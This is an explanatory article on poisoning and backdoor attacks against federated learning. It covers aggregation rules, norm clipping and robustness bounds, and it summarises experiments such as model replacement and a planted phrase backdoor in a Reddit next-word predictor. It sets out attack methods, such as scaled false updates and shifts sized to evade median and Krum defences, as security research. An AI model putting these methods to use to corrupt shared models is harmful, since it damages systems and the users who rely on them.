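# Privacy and manipulation in federated learning: does keeping data on user devices make a system safer?

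## How federated learning works, and why it was expected to resist poisoning

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without gathering the data in one place. A central server sends the model to participants, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own records and returns only the changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. The server combines these changes into a new version, sends that out, and the cycle repeats. Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced the term in 2016. By 2019, Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple was using it in its QuickType keyboard and "Hey Siri" voice classifier (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, 2019).

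The main reason for federated learning is privacy. A company that never collects what people type has no archive of it to leak. A system can protect privacy without protecting integrity, meaning whether the model does what its makers intended. Keeping data on phones seems to help with integrity too, because if nobody outside a phone can see or change the data on it, an attacker who wants to corrupt the model has little to work with. How well the system protects integrity depends on some details of the training process.

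### One training round on a phone keyboard

The model behind a keyboard's next-word suggestions has to be trained on examples of how people write, and the best examples are the messages on their phones. Avent and colleagues divide a typical round of federated learning into five steps.

The server first selects clients, perhaps only phones that are plugged in, idle and on unmetered wi-fi, so that training does not get in the owner's way. The selected phones download a training program and the current global model, the shared version that the server keeps. Each phone runs the program on its owner's typing. The program takes a few sentences, compares the model's guess at each next word with the word the person typed, shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess, and repeats this with the next few sentences. The phone's update is the difference between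 the final parameters and the ones it downloaded. Each phone sends its update to the server, which combines the updates, dropping slow phones once enough others have answered. The server then applies the combined update to the global model and starts a new round, mostly with different phones.

The formula for combining the updates is the aggregation rule, and the usual one is a plain average. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses*, write it as

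$$\theta_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i|}{|D|}\,\theta_{i,t}$$

where $\theta_{i,t}$ stands for client $i$'s parameters after local training in round $t$, $|D_i|$ for the number of examples the client trained on, and $|D|$ for the total over all $n$ clients. Because the weights add up to one, this amounts to adding the weighted average of the updates to the old global model. If 1,000 phones each train on 200 sentences, each update counts for one thousandth. The server cannot count the 200 sentences for itself, since they never leave the phone.

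Avent and colleagues give orders of magnitude for systems of this kind: a population of a million to ten billion devices, 50 to 5,000 devices in each round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds, taking one to ten days in total. The half-trained versions make no suggestions to users. Engineers check the finished model, compare it with the previous one on some phones, and release it in stages. They have a decent chance of catching a keyboard that has become useless, but are much less likely to catch one that misbehaves only after a single rare phrase.

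### Many phones, or a few hospitals

Researchers use the term "federated learning" for two rather different arrangements. "Cross-device" systems train on very large numbers of phones or other personal devices. "Cross-silo" systems connect a few organisations, such as hospitals that each have too few patients with a rare disease to train a model alone. The table uses typical values from Avent and colleagues.

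| | Many devices | A few organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Up to 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Availability | A fraction at any time; 5% or more of a round's clients typically drop out | Nearly all, nearly always |
| Participation | Usually once per training task | Potentially every round |
| Identity | The server uses no client identifiers | The server can address each client by name |

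These differences affect how much influence an attacker can have. Someone who controls a single phone among hundreds of millions may get to send only one update during training, or none. Someone who controls one hospital out of ten can contribute a tenth of the average in every round, if the hospitals have equal amounts of data. Avent and colleagues likewise write that one client may be insignificant in the first setting but have "enormous impact" in the second.

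In a 2025 European Union report on federated learning, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Spanish Data Protection Agency observe that phone owners generally lack the expertise and resources that organisations can put into securing their systems. Phones, the clients with the least weight, are therefore usually also the easiest to take over, and much of the argument about them is over how many an attacker can control.

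### Kinds of poisoning and kinds of attacker

Poisoning means interfering with training so that the finished model is wrong in some way. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples. On the keyboard, a person could type the same false statement several hundred times, or a malicious app could write into the typing history. The phone then runs the normal training procedure on the corrupted text. In model poisoning, the attacker sends a false update directly, whether or not any typing could have produced it.

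Data poisoning also ends in a changed update, so Avent and colleagues treat it as a special case of model poisoning. They conjecture that model poisoning is provably stronger, but say they know of no formal statement of this. They also point out that far more people may be able to feed a phone bad data than to change the update it sends. Data poisoning could therefore be at least as dangerous, even if it is the weaker attack.

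Some attackers want to make the model worse on most inputs, which is called an untargeted attack. Others plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only on inputs they have chosen and leaves its general performance intact. In the standard example, an attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird", and the model then mistakes any green car with the mark for a bird. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that an attacker's updates can make a model misclassify all green cars without any mark, so nobody has to tamper with the picture later. A backdoored keyboard model could complete one particular phrase with a word of the attacker's choice and otherwise work normally.

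The two goals overlap, since an attack on a feature that every input shares is in effect untargeted. But untargeted attacks are much easier to detect than backdoors. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks compiled for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write that ordinary performance measures usually reveal an untargeted attack, because accuracy falls sharply. A backdoor can leave those measures unchanged. Avent and colleagues warn that the model's training accuracy, whether overall or for each client, may not be enough to reveal one.

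An attacker's clients may be compromised or fake. A compromised client is a real participant's device, holding real data, that the attacker has taken over. A fake client has no user and no genuine data behind it, and security researchers call fake clients Sybils when one attacker controls many of them. An attacker has to compromise phones one at a time, using malware or some other method, but creating fake clients may require only enough accounts or emulated devices to pass the server's checks. Avent and colleagues note that Sybils may be much harder to detect in federated learning than elsewhere, because the operator cannot look at client data and so cannot see that a client has no genuine data. They also leave open what fraction of clients an attacker could realistically control, which matters because a defence that works when one client in ten thousand is malicious may fail when one in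 ten is.

### Why it looked safe

The expectation that federated learning would resist poisoning finds support in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey of attacks on training data by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020). The survey describes federated attackers as weak because they "only have access to a small slice of the training data", while the rest comes from many users whose varied data the attackers do not know. But it also says that these attackers have complete control over their own inputs, their labels and the updates they send, and it warns that "privacy may be at odds with security".

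In its strongest form the optimistic view combines three claims, which stand or fall separately.

**The attacker cannot see other people's data.** Many of the most effective poisoning methods need this data to search for the bad examples that will do the most damage once the model has trained on them together with everyone else's. NIST notes that such methods may require access to both the model and the training data. An older case from spam filtering shows how access to other people's data helps an attacker. Attackers of the SpamBayes filter sent spam stuffed with words from legitimate email, so that the filter, after training on it, began to mark legitimate email as spam. As Goldblum and colleagues recount, an attacker with a sample of the victim's real mail could match its vocabulary and make the poison very hard to notice. An attacker without a sample could still carry out a cruder version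 of the attack using a dictionary of likely words.

Attackers in federated learning do not see other clients' data, but any client in a round receives the global model, which reflects what training has so far extracted from everyone's data. Avent and colleagues point out that the "black box" attacker, who cannot inspect the model's parameters, is generally not the relevant one here. By contrast, someone who only uploads sentences to a company's server normally could not inspect the model during training.

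Federated learning was expected to resist poisoning partly because of dilution, since one client among millions has little influence on the model. Suppose a keyboard model trains for 3,000 rounds with 1,000 phones in each, which is well within the typical range. A phone that takes part once supplies one of three million contributions. If the attacker can only type misleading sentences, and the phone processes them as intended, it is hard to see how that contribution could do lasting harm. This argument hardly applies when the clients are ten hospitals. Even with millions of phones, it depends on updates being of broadly similar size, because a plain average fixes the weight of each update but doesn't limit how large its numbers can be.

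When a company keeps everyone's typing in one database, an intruder or a disloyal employee can alter the records of any number of users at once. Federated learning removes that database. The European Union report notes that a single breach is very unlikely to expose all the personal data behind a model, and the same reasoning applies to altering the data. However, the server that does the averaging is still a central target. Avent and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who captures it can easily plant a backdoor or ruin the model. They reasonably set this danger aside because it is much the same in ordinary distributed training.

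Current security guidance is divided on whether federated learning protects against poisoning, even within OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used advice on software security. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, part of its list of the main risks to applications built on large language models, recommends testing models with "adversarial techniques, such as federated learning, to minimize the impact of data perturbations". However, federated learning is a way of training models, not testing them, and the document does not explain how it would help. *Development-time threats*, from a separate OWASP project, acknowledges that distributing training data can reduce some risks, but lists "more attack surface for poisoning" among the drawbacks of federated learning, because a large network of clients may include malicious ones.

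### The fair comparison

Federated learning's resistance to poisoning is best judged against that of a system in which a company collects the same users' typing on its own server and trains the model there. Federated learning will look bad compared with training on a fixed collection of texts that trusted staff have checked, but such a collection could not have taught the keyboard how its users write today.

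That company's central system can be poisoned too, because its users choose what they type and an attacker can open accounts and upload rubbish. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks on non-federated recommendation systems in which fake users post product ratings to promote an item to real customers. The central system also has two of the protections claimed for federated learning. Someone who uploads a few sentences cannot read other people's uploads, and those sentences are as small a part of the whole as they would be if they had stayed on a phone. Of the three claims, only the absence of a central store gives federated learning a real advantage, and it helps against intruders and insiders rather than dishonest participants.

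Against this stand two losses, and both favour the dishonest participant.

Federated learning gives an attacker more control over the computation. When training happens on a central server, an attacker can contribute only examples, and the company's own program works out how each one changes the model. In federated learning that program runs on the client, where an attacker can replace it. Avent and colleagues describe an attacker who can ignore the prescribed training procedure and build an update for exactly the effect they want. The attacker also gains a smaller advantage in timing. Someone who supplies data to a central system often has to choose the poisoned data before training starts, whereas a federated participant who returns in later rounds can watch the model change and adjust. On phones this is a concern mainly if the attacker controls many of them, since a single phone is rarely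 selected more than once.

Federated learning also takes away the company's ability to inspect the training data. A company that holds the data can examine it before training, and NIST lists several ways to do so. One early method tests each example and discards it if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. Others look for outliers, group the examples into clusters to isolate suspicious ones, or correct labels that seem to have been flipped. Another family of defences splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote, so that a few bad examples can corrupt only a few votes.

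According to the European and Spanish authorities, a developer who collects training data centrally can check whether each source's data is complete, current and from a credible origin, and leave out data that falls short. The developer can also check whether records from different sources agree. In federated learning, nobody can compare sources or check the training data as a whole, and it may be difficult to judge whether a source is credible. For a keyboard, this means that nobody can notice that 4,000 phones contain the same sentence, or that a supposed user has never written anything else.

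The authorities suggest substitutes, but these are weaker than what they replace. The server can ask clients for statistics about their data, which works if the clients answer truthfully. It can test whether adding a client's model improves the global one, although this would miss a backdoor that doesn't affect accuracy. It can also measure how far a client's parameters moved during training, but the authorities report conflicting advice on how to interpret the result. Some researchers take a large movement as a sign of good data when clients' data is alike, while others find that the opposite may hold when it is not. Clients' data usually varies, and teenagers, lawyers and people who write in two languages produce honest updates that differ a lot. This makes false updates harder to detect, and an operator who discards whatever looks unusual will also discard some real users' updates.

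Inspecting data centrally does not fully prevent poisoning. NIST reports that cleaning the data works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of it and less well against stealthy attacks, and that some cleaning methods failed against backdoors in malware detectors where the attacker left the labels correct. It also cites a result that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Avent and colleagues mention similar failures against attackers who adapt to the cleaning method. The operator of a federated system therefore gives up an imperfect tool, but one that makes attacks harder. Most established methods of inspecting or cleaning data need either the clients' data or a clean sample that resembles it.

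Keeping data on the phone hides it from both the attacker and the defender, and the privacy tools that operators add can further reduce what the defender sees. Updates carry traces of the data behind them, so the server's operator might be able to reconstruct some of what a person typed. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, addresses this by showing the server only the sum of the updates. Goldblum and colleagues were referring to this protocol when they wrote that privacy was at odds with security, because a server that sees only the sum cannot screen individual updates for corruption. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output, which systems usually enforce by adding random noise. Its conflict with security is less clear, because limiting one person's influence would seem to limit one attacker's influence too.

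Liang and colleagues conclude that federated learning is at greater risk of poisoning than central training because the defender cannot see the participants' data or local training. They seem right about what the defender loses, but reduced visibility alone does not establish that the overall risk is greater. They do not measure the two systems side by side or count the absence of a central data store as an advantage. They also do not address how much harm a dishonest client can do when its update is averaged with thousands of honest ones.

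## Mathematical results on how far one participant can move a shared model

Plain averaging puts no limit on the size of an update, so even a client with a tiny share of the weight can have a large effect on the shared model. Researchers have worked out how much control this gives a dishonest client, and how much the server can reduce that control by limiting the updates or combining them with a method other than plain averaging.

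### One client against a plain average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single dishonest client can set the server's average to any value. They call such a client Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a component that may behave in any way.

Suppose that $n$ clients count equally, that the honest ones send the updates $u_1$ to $u_{n-1}$, and that the attacker wants the average to come out as $v$. The attacker sends

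$$nv-(u_1+\dots+u_{n-1})$$

The updates then add up to $nv$, so their average is $v$. The same method works for any weighted average in which the attacker's weight is not zero, so giving more weight to clients with more data does not prevent the attack.

The attacker in this proof knows what everyone else has sent, which a client in federated learning normally does not. So take 100 clients, and an attacker who knows nothing about the other 99 and simply sends $100v$. The average is now

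$$\frac{1}{100}\left(100v+\sum_{i=1}^{99}u_i\right)=v+\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{99}u_i$$

An attacker who doesn't know the honest clients' updates misses the target by the sum of those updates divided by 100, which is almost exactly how far the honest clients would have moved the model without the attacker. This error may be large early in training, but it is small late in training because honest updates largely cancel once the model suits the honest clients as a group. For example, if the attacker wants to move a parameter by −3 and the honest clients would have moved it by 0.2, the parameter moves by about −2.8. Near the end of training, when the honest movement might be 0.01, the parameter moves by about −2.99.

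A client that takes part in consecutive rounds can reduce even this error. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, describe an attacker that compares two successive versions of the global model and subtracts its own contribution from the change to get the sum of everyone else's. It then assumes that the others will send much the same in the next round. The attacker needs only the two models and the size of the server's training step. A hospital that participates in every round receives both models anyway, but a phone that the server selects only once does not. Keeping individual updates secret doesn't prevent this attack, because it uses only their sum.

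### Limiting the size of each update

The simplest remedy is norm clipping. The norm of an update is its overall length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The server fixes a limit $C$ and shrinks any longer update to length $C$, leaving its direction unchanged. A clipped update can move the average of $n$ clients by at most $C/n$, so $m$ attackers who all push the same way can move it by at most

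$$\frac{mC}{n}$$

If the server limits each update to a size of 1 and ten of 1,000 clients are attackers, together they can shift the average by at most 0.01 per round. Honest updates from those ten clients could have shifted it by up to 0.01 in the opposite direction, so the attacked average can differ from the correct one by up to 0.02. The limit prevents attackers who control few clients from compensating by sending very large updates.

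However, the limit applies to each round separately, and pushes in the same direction add up. At 0.01 per round, the ten attackers could contribute a total push of 5 over 500 rounds and 100 over 10,000 rounds if they took part in every round. By comparison, a single honest update can never exceed 1. The model would usually be displaced less than these totals suggest, because honest clients train from the displaced model and their updates pull it back wherever it has become worse on their data. This correction generally counteracts an attempt to ruin the model in every round, but it may do very little against a backdoor that depends on a phrase nobody else types, since no honest client has data that would correct it.

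How much clipping helps also depends on the choice of $C$. If honest updates typically have length 0.1, a limit of 1 lets each attacker send an update ten times as long as a typical honest one. A limit of 0.05 would halve the typical honest update and slow down training, and it would shrink updates most for clients whose data differ most from what the current model predicts.

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested such a cap on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ten honest users held 6,000 images each, and one attacker tried to make the shared model label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, with 9 becoming 0. In one version of the system, a user's pull on the shared model grew without limit as the distance between that user's own model and the shared one increased, and the attacker succeeded. In another version, each user's pull had a fixed maximum, and the attack failed.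 The failure is weaker evidence than the success, because the researchers acknowledge that their attack is not the best one possible against a cap.

### Medians, trimmed means and Krum

Clipping treats each update on its own, whereas robust aggregation compares the updates with one another. For each parameter, the median takes the middle value, and the trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

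Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one client's entire update. For each of the $n$ updates, it adds up the squared distances to the nearest $n-f-2$ others, where $f$ is the number of dishonest clients the server wants to tolerate, and it picks the update with the smallest total. It must count only near neighbours, because if the server chose the update closest to all the others, two attackers could work together to control the choice. One would send an update very far away to shift the centre of the whole set, and the other would send an update at that shifted centre, which the server would then select.

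For example, seven clients each send a value for one parameter. The five honest clients send 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, which average 1.0, and the two attackers both send 50. A plain average of all seven values gives 15. The median gives 1.2, as do Krum with $f=2$ and a trimmed mean that drops two values at each end. The attackers still shift the result by 0.2, but sending 5,000 instead of 50 would not shift it further.

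If the attackers still send 50 but the honest values are spread ten times as widely around the same average, at −4, 0, 1, 3 and 5, all three rules give 3, and the error grows from 0.2 to 2. The rules can exclude values far beyond anything honest clients send, but they can't identify which values inside the honest range are the right ones. Differences between honest clients' data, known as heterogeneity, widen that range.

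### Why half is the limit

No rule can avoid this problem entirely. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that once half the clients are dishonest, no learning algorithm can guarantee that the final model's distance from the honest clients' average is at most some multiple of the largest disagreement between any two honest clients, however large the multiple. If $F$ of the $N$ clients are dishonest, the multiple must be at least $F/(N-F)$.

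An example shows where that fraction comes from. Suppose a rule must withstand ten dishonest clients out of 100, and the server receives 90 zeros and ten ones. If the ten clients that sent ones are the attackers, all the honest clients sent 0, and the rule has to return 0. But those ten could be honest people with unusual data, with the attackers among the other 90. The honest average is then 10/90, or about 0.11. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so the rule must still return 0, which is now wrong by about 0.11. If the rule had to withstand 50 dishonest clients and the server received 50 zeros and 50 ones, either half could be the honest one, so no single answer would be right in both cases.

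Known guarantees for particular rules weaken as the share of attackers approaches half of the clients. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, study the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the clients' models. If a share $\theta$ of the clients is corrupt, their bound on the model's excess error contains the factor $1/(1-2\theta)^2$ and also grows with the distance between the best model and the honest model furthest from it. For a slightly modified Krum with $f$ corrupt clients out of $n$, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) derives a bound that multiplies the variance of the honest updates by $6(1+f/(n-2f))$. The table evaluates both formulas for 100 clients. Its columns measure different things, so only the change down each column is meaningful.

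| Dishonest clients out of 100 | Smallest multiple any algorithm can guarantee | Factor for the geometric median | Coefficient for modified Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 6.06 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.56 | 6.75 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 25 | 18 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 2,500 | 153 |

The relevant share of attackers is their share in each round, which can differ from their share of the whole population. If a fifth of all clients are dishonest and the server picks five at random, attackers will form a majority in about one round in 17. If it picks 50, the chance that they make up even half is below one in 50,000. Attacker majorities are therefore mostly a problem for systems with small rounds. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, proves that a system can stay robust while only some clients take part in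 each round, if the server clips (limits the size of) the differences between successive gradients. A gradient is the list of numbers that gives the direction in which training moves the parameters. Clipping still limits the damage in a round where a median would follow the attackers.

### Honest people with unusual data

The case of the 90 zeros and ten ones can also arise in a keyboard model. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 phones in a round belong to people who write in Catalan, and that one parameter matters only for Catalan words. Updates from the 50 phones would move it by 1, and updates from the other 950 would move it by 0. A plain average moves it by 0.05, and over many rounds the model learns the words. The median never moves it. Nor does a trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom 5 per cent, because the Catalan phones' updates are the top 5 per cent. Krum keeps only one update,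 which will almost certainly come from the majority.

An operator who protects against 5 per cent of clients therefore risks ignoring any honest group of that size. Farhadkhani and colleagues regard this as an ethical problem as well as a technical one. They argue, for example, that removing outliers in content moderation, where honest users disagree about which words are abusive, amounts to ignoring minorities' views. An attacker who supplies strategically chosen data can also always claim to hold an unusual opinion.

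Many of the stronger guarantees assume this difficulty away. Blanchard and colleagues require honest clients to draw their data independently from one common source, as do Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*. Under that assumption, and for models whose error has a single well-defined minimum, Zhu and colleagues show that no method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times

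$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{s}+\frac{d}{ns}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of dishonest clients, $s$ the number of examples each client holds, $n$ the number of clients and $d$ the number of parameters. The second term is ordinary statistical error, and it shrinks as more clients join. The first term is the attackers' doing and does not depend on $n$ at all. A system with a hundred million phones is no better protected by this measure than one with a thousand, if the same proportion is dishonest. Size helps only if it makes that proportion harder to reach.

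The median and the trimmed mean fall short of this limit by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, or 1,000 for a model with a million parameters. An attacker can shift every parameter slightly, too little to stand out in any of them, and the small errors add up. Zhu and colleagues propose rules that look at all the parameters together and mostly avoid this loss, but in their basic form these rules need far more computation.

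Krum's original guarantee requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient to be small compared with the length of that gradient, a condition that is also hard to meet. For 100 clients, ten of them dishonest, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues requires the distance to be less than about a twentieth of the gradient's length. As training approaches its end, the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the differences between clients generally remain, so the guarantee stops applying at the stage when the attacker who sends $100v$ is most accurate. Clients can reduce the random part of their error by training on more examples at a time, but this does not reduce real differences between people.

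### What these guarantees owe to secrecy

The bounds for Krum, the median and the geometric median do not depend on hiding data from the attacker. Blanchard and colleagues assume that dishonest clients have full knowledge of the system, including the other clients' updates, and can cooperate. Zhu and colleagues assume that they have complete knowledge of the system and the learning algorithm. Pillutla and colleagues allow a corrupt update to depend on the data distributions of all devices.

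These guarantees hold against an attacker who sees everything, so they also hold against one who sees little. They therefore don't support the idea that federated learning is safe because the attacker can't see the rest of the data. The same bounds would apply if the operator published every client's typing. To show that secrecy protects the model, someone would have to prove a tighter bound for attackers who lack the data, or measure how much worse those attackers do.

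### Poisoning with examples that look normal

All the attackers so far have been free to send false updates. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018), in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, ask what an attacker can achieve with training examples alone. They suppose that $m$ parties supply data, that the attacker controls $k$ of them, and that it can alter a proportion $p$ of what those parties contribute. They prove that for any learning procedure there is an attack that increases the model's average error on a chosen example by an amount proportional to

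$$p\cdot\frac{k}{m}$$

Another version of the attack makes it more likely, by a similar amount, that the model's overall error exceeds a chosen level.

On its turn to supply an example, the attacker draws a candidate from the normal data, simulates the rest of the training with other plausible data, and checks whether the resulting model makes the mistake the attacker wants. If so, it tends to keep the candidate; otherwise it draws another. An honest party might have supplied any of these examples. If the original data contain no wrong labels, the attacker's labels are also correct, and a central operator who inspected the examples one by one would find nothing false.

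The result depends on two conditions. First, the model must already make the mistake with some fixed probability, because the attacker can only favour outcomes that sometimes happen anyway. Second, the attacker must be able to draw samples from the honest parties' data. Secrecy matters for the second condition, because a client that knows only its own records can't run the simulation as the theorem defines it. The attacker might use similar public data instead, but the theorem doesn't cover how well that would work.

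The guaranteed effect is also small. By the paper's approximate formula, an attacker who fully controls one of ten hospitals could raise a 10 per cent chance of a particular mistake to about 10.45 per cent. For an attacker who controls one phone among a million, the guaranteed increase is less than one in twenty million. These figures are minimums, since a better attack may exist against any particular system. Still, they fit the intuition that someone who can only submit ordinary-looking data has less influence when there are more participants.

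### Are false updates stronger than bad data?

Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues conjectured in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) that model poisoning is provably stronger than data poisoning. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that the two are equally powerful in one setting, personalised federated learning, where each user has their own model and a penalty keeps it close to a shared global model. They showed that if an attacker can steer the global model to a target by sending false gradients, it can also bring the model as close as it likes to that target by supplying a suitable dataset and then following the rules.

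The proof works backwards from a successful attack in which the false gradients settle to a constant value. An honest user with a certain personal model would have the same effect on the global model as those gradients. The attacker works out that personal model, generates questions, and labels them with the answers the model would give. With enough of these examples, honest training on the attacker's device produces the required personal model, which then moves the global model to the target.

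Each step needs an assumption:

- A user who supplies enough consistent data must end up with the personal model that the data describe.
- The error functions must be convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so that training can't get stuck in a separate valley.
- The server must keep its step size constant.
- The false gradients must converge.

Linear and logistic regression, two simple and widely used kinds of model, satisfy the conditions on the model. Deep neural networks generally do not, because many different settings of their parameters compute the same function, so data cannot single out one setting. According to the paper, the theory essentially applies to a network's last layer if training changes only that layer, though the attacker must then be able to construct inputs that produce particular values inside the network.

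An attacker can succeed with a modest amount of data. In the digit experiment, Farhadkhani and colleagues changed how the model labelled every digit by using 2,000 poisoned images against 60,000 honest ones. However, those images contained pixel values outside the normal range, and an attack restricted to valid images needed significantly more of them. For linear regression, a single poisoned example is enough, but its size has to grow with the number of users. The researchers note that basic outlier detection could flag it. That requires access to the data, and in a federated system the example would stay on the attacker's device.

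The theorem answers the 2019 conjecture for the systems it covers but leaves it open for the deep networks most people now have in mind. It also concerns the model that training eventually settles on. An attacker who sends $100v$ in the last round before the operator releases the model relies on a sudden jump, and the theorem does not show that typed sentences could reproduce it. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey, overstates the result by reporting that the two kinds of attack "are in fact equivalent" without mentioning these conditions.

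Even so, the result weakens one argument for treating false updates as a purely theoretical danger. Forcing every client to run the official training program would block direct model poisoning, but in the settings the theorem covers, an attacker could achieve the same effect by choosing the training data. The attacker's client could still prove that it carried out every computation correctly.

### From worst cases to likely attacks

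None of these theorems gives the probability of a successful attack. A bound such as $mC/n$ takes the number of attackers as given, so it is the same whether compromising ten phones in every round would cost a few hundred dollars or be practically impossible. The guarantees for robust aggregation cover the most damaging attack that perfectly informed and coordinated clients could carry out, which may be far worse than anything a real attacker would manage. Malinovskii lists "realistic Byzantine robustness" as a direction for future work.

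Most of the bounds also measure how far the parameters move, not how the change affects users. Two shifts of the same size can have very different effects. One may change a few suggestions that nobody notices, while the other makes the keyboard complete a politician's name with an insult. A model can therefore contain a backdoor despite being close to the honest model, or be far from it without harming anybody.

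## Experiments in which attackers know only their own data

Experiments can measure how far secrecy protects a model, which the guarantees for robust aggregation do not settle. Researchers give the attacker control of some real clients, hide everyone else's data, and measure how much damage the attacker still does. They have run such tests since at least 2018, nearly always in simulations where one machine runs all the clients.

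### Replacing the whole model

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) tested an attacker who controlled one or a few clients and saw only those clients' data and the global model. They used two tasks. In the first, 100 clients each held part of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the server picked ten clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars, such as green ones, as birds. In the second, 83,293 Reddit users trained a next-word predictor on their own posts, with 100 users per round, and the attacker wanted the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". In both tasks, the server took a plain average of the clients' updates.

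The obvious attack, training on mislabelled pictures and sending the resulting update at its natural size, failed because averaging cancelled most of the update and the honest clients soon erased the rest. The researchers then multiplied the update by 100, which is essentially the $100v$ attack from the theory. They call this model replacement because the average is close to the model the attacker trained locally.

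A single scaled update raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100 per cent without changing the model's accuracy on its normal task. The backdoor then faded gradually, but even a poor one, which completed the common phrase "like driving" with "Jeep", still worked more than 20 rounds later.

Attackers with several clients can repeat the attack. On the photographs, an attacker who sent false updates from 1 per cent of clients did as well as one who only corrupted the data on 20 per cent. On Reddit, false updates from about eight clients, or 0.01 per cent, were enough for an average success rate of 50 per cent. The paper is inconsistent about how many clients data poisoning needed for the same effect, giving 400 in the introduction but 2.5 per cent, which would be about 2,000, in the results section. Both figures are at least 50 times the number needed with false updates.

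Unusual triggers lasted longest, which helps to explain why the attacker didn't need other people's data. Most of the word predictor's parameters belong to individual words, and an honest client changes only those for words its user has typed. The parameters for a rare phrase therefore stay roughly where the attacker left them. The attacker only needs to know that other people's data seldom contains the trigger, and can ensure this by choosing an unusual one.

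In the photograph experiment, only the attacker had training pictures with the chosen feature, and the researchers measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three pictures. The success rates therefore show that the model reliably misclassified the cars in those three pictures, but they are weaker evidence about green cars in general.

Norm clipping also removes most of the attack's effect. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems, which seems fair for any server that clips updates. But Goldblum and colleagues note that later researchers adapted the attack to keep the size and spread of its updates within limits, so the attacker has to succeed with small changes.

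### Estimating honest updates from a sample

An attacker has to know what honest updates look like to get past aggregation rules such as the median and Krum, and keeping those updates secret should make that hard.

In *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), the attacker uses only data from the clients it controls. Each corrupted client first trains honestly. For every parameter, the attacker then calculates the average of these honest results and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. All the corrupted clients report the same value, shifted from the average by a fixed number of standard deviations. The shift is small enough that some honest clients, by chance, lie further from the average.

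In the paper's worked example, an attacker controls 24 of 50 clients and needs two more for a majority. If honest values follow a bell curve, about two of the 50 should lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the average. The attacker has its clients report a value at that point. With those two honest clients above it, the attacker's value becomes the median.

The method works because a sample's accuracy depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. An opinion poll of 1,000 people, for example, is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. If an attacker controls twelve representative clients, its estimate of the average honest value will typically be off by about 0.3 standard deviations, whether there are 39 other clients or 39 million.

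An attacker who knows only their own data can still use the global model, which already reflects everyone's data, to predict roughly what updates other people's phones will send. All honest clients in a round start from that model and run the same program, so their updates differ only as far as their data differ.

Baruch and colleagues ran tests with 51 clients on the CIFAR-10 photographs and the MNIST digits. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, on which the model reached 59.6 per cent accuracy without an attack. The Bulyan rule combines Krum with a trimmed mean. The backdoor was meant to make the model give the attacker's chosen label to any picture with a bright square in one corner.

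| Aggregation rule | Fall in accuracy, as a share of the original (20% of clients corrupted) | Pictures with the square that received the attacker's label (24% corrupted) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 7% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 81% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84% |
| Krum | 66% | 95% |

Plain averaging, with no defence, did best because it diluted the attackers' small shift with the honest majority's values, while Krum often selected an attacker's parameters. Krum lost a third of its accuracy when only 5 per cent of clients were corrupt. These results don't justify going without a defence, because plain averaging remains open to model replacement, and a more aggressive version of the same backdoor succeeded against it every time on MNIST.

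Strictly speaking, Baruch and colleagues studied distributed training rather than federated learning. In distributed training, one dataset is split at random among the clients, so all honest clients hold similar data. That is the best case for an attacker who wants to generalise from its own clients, but data such as people's typing vary much more between clients.

### What secrecy is worth

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, came closest to measuring the value of secrecy directly. They ran the same untargeted attack twice against 100 clients, 20 of which the attacker controlled. The attacker could read every client's data and update in the full-knowledge run, but only those of its own 20 clients in the partial-knowledge run. The clients' data differed, with about half the examples of each class in the ten-class datasets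 going to one tenth of the clients.

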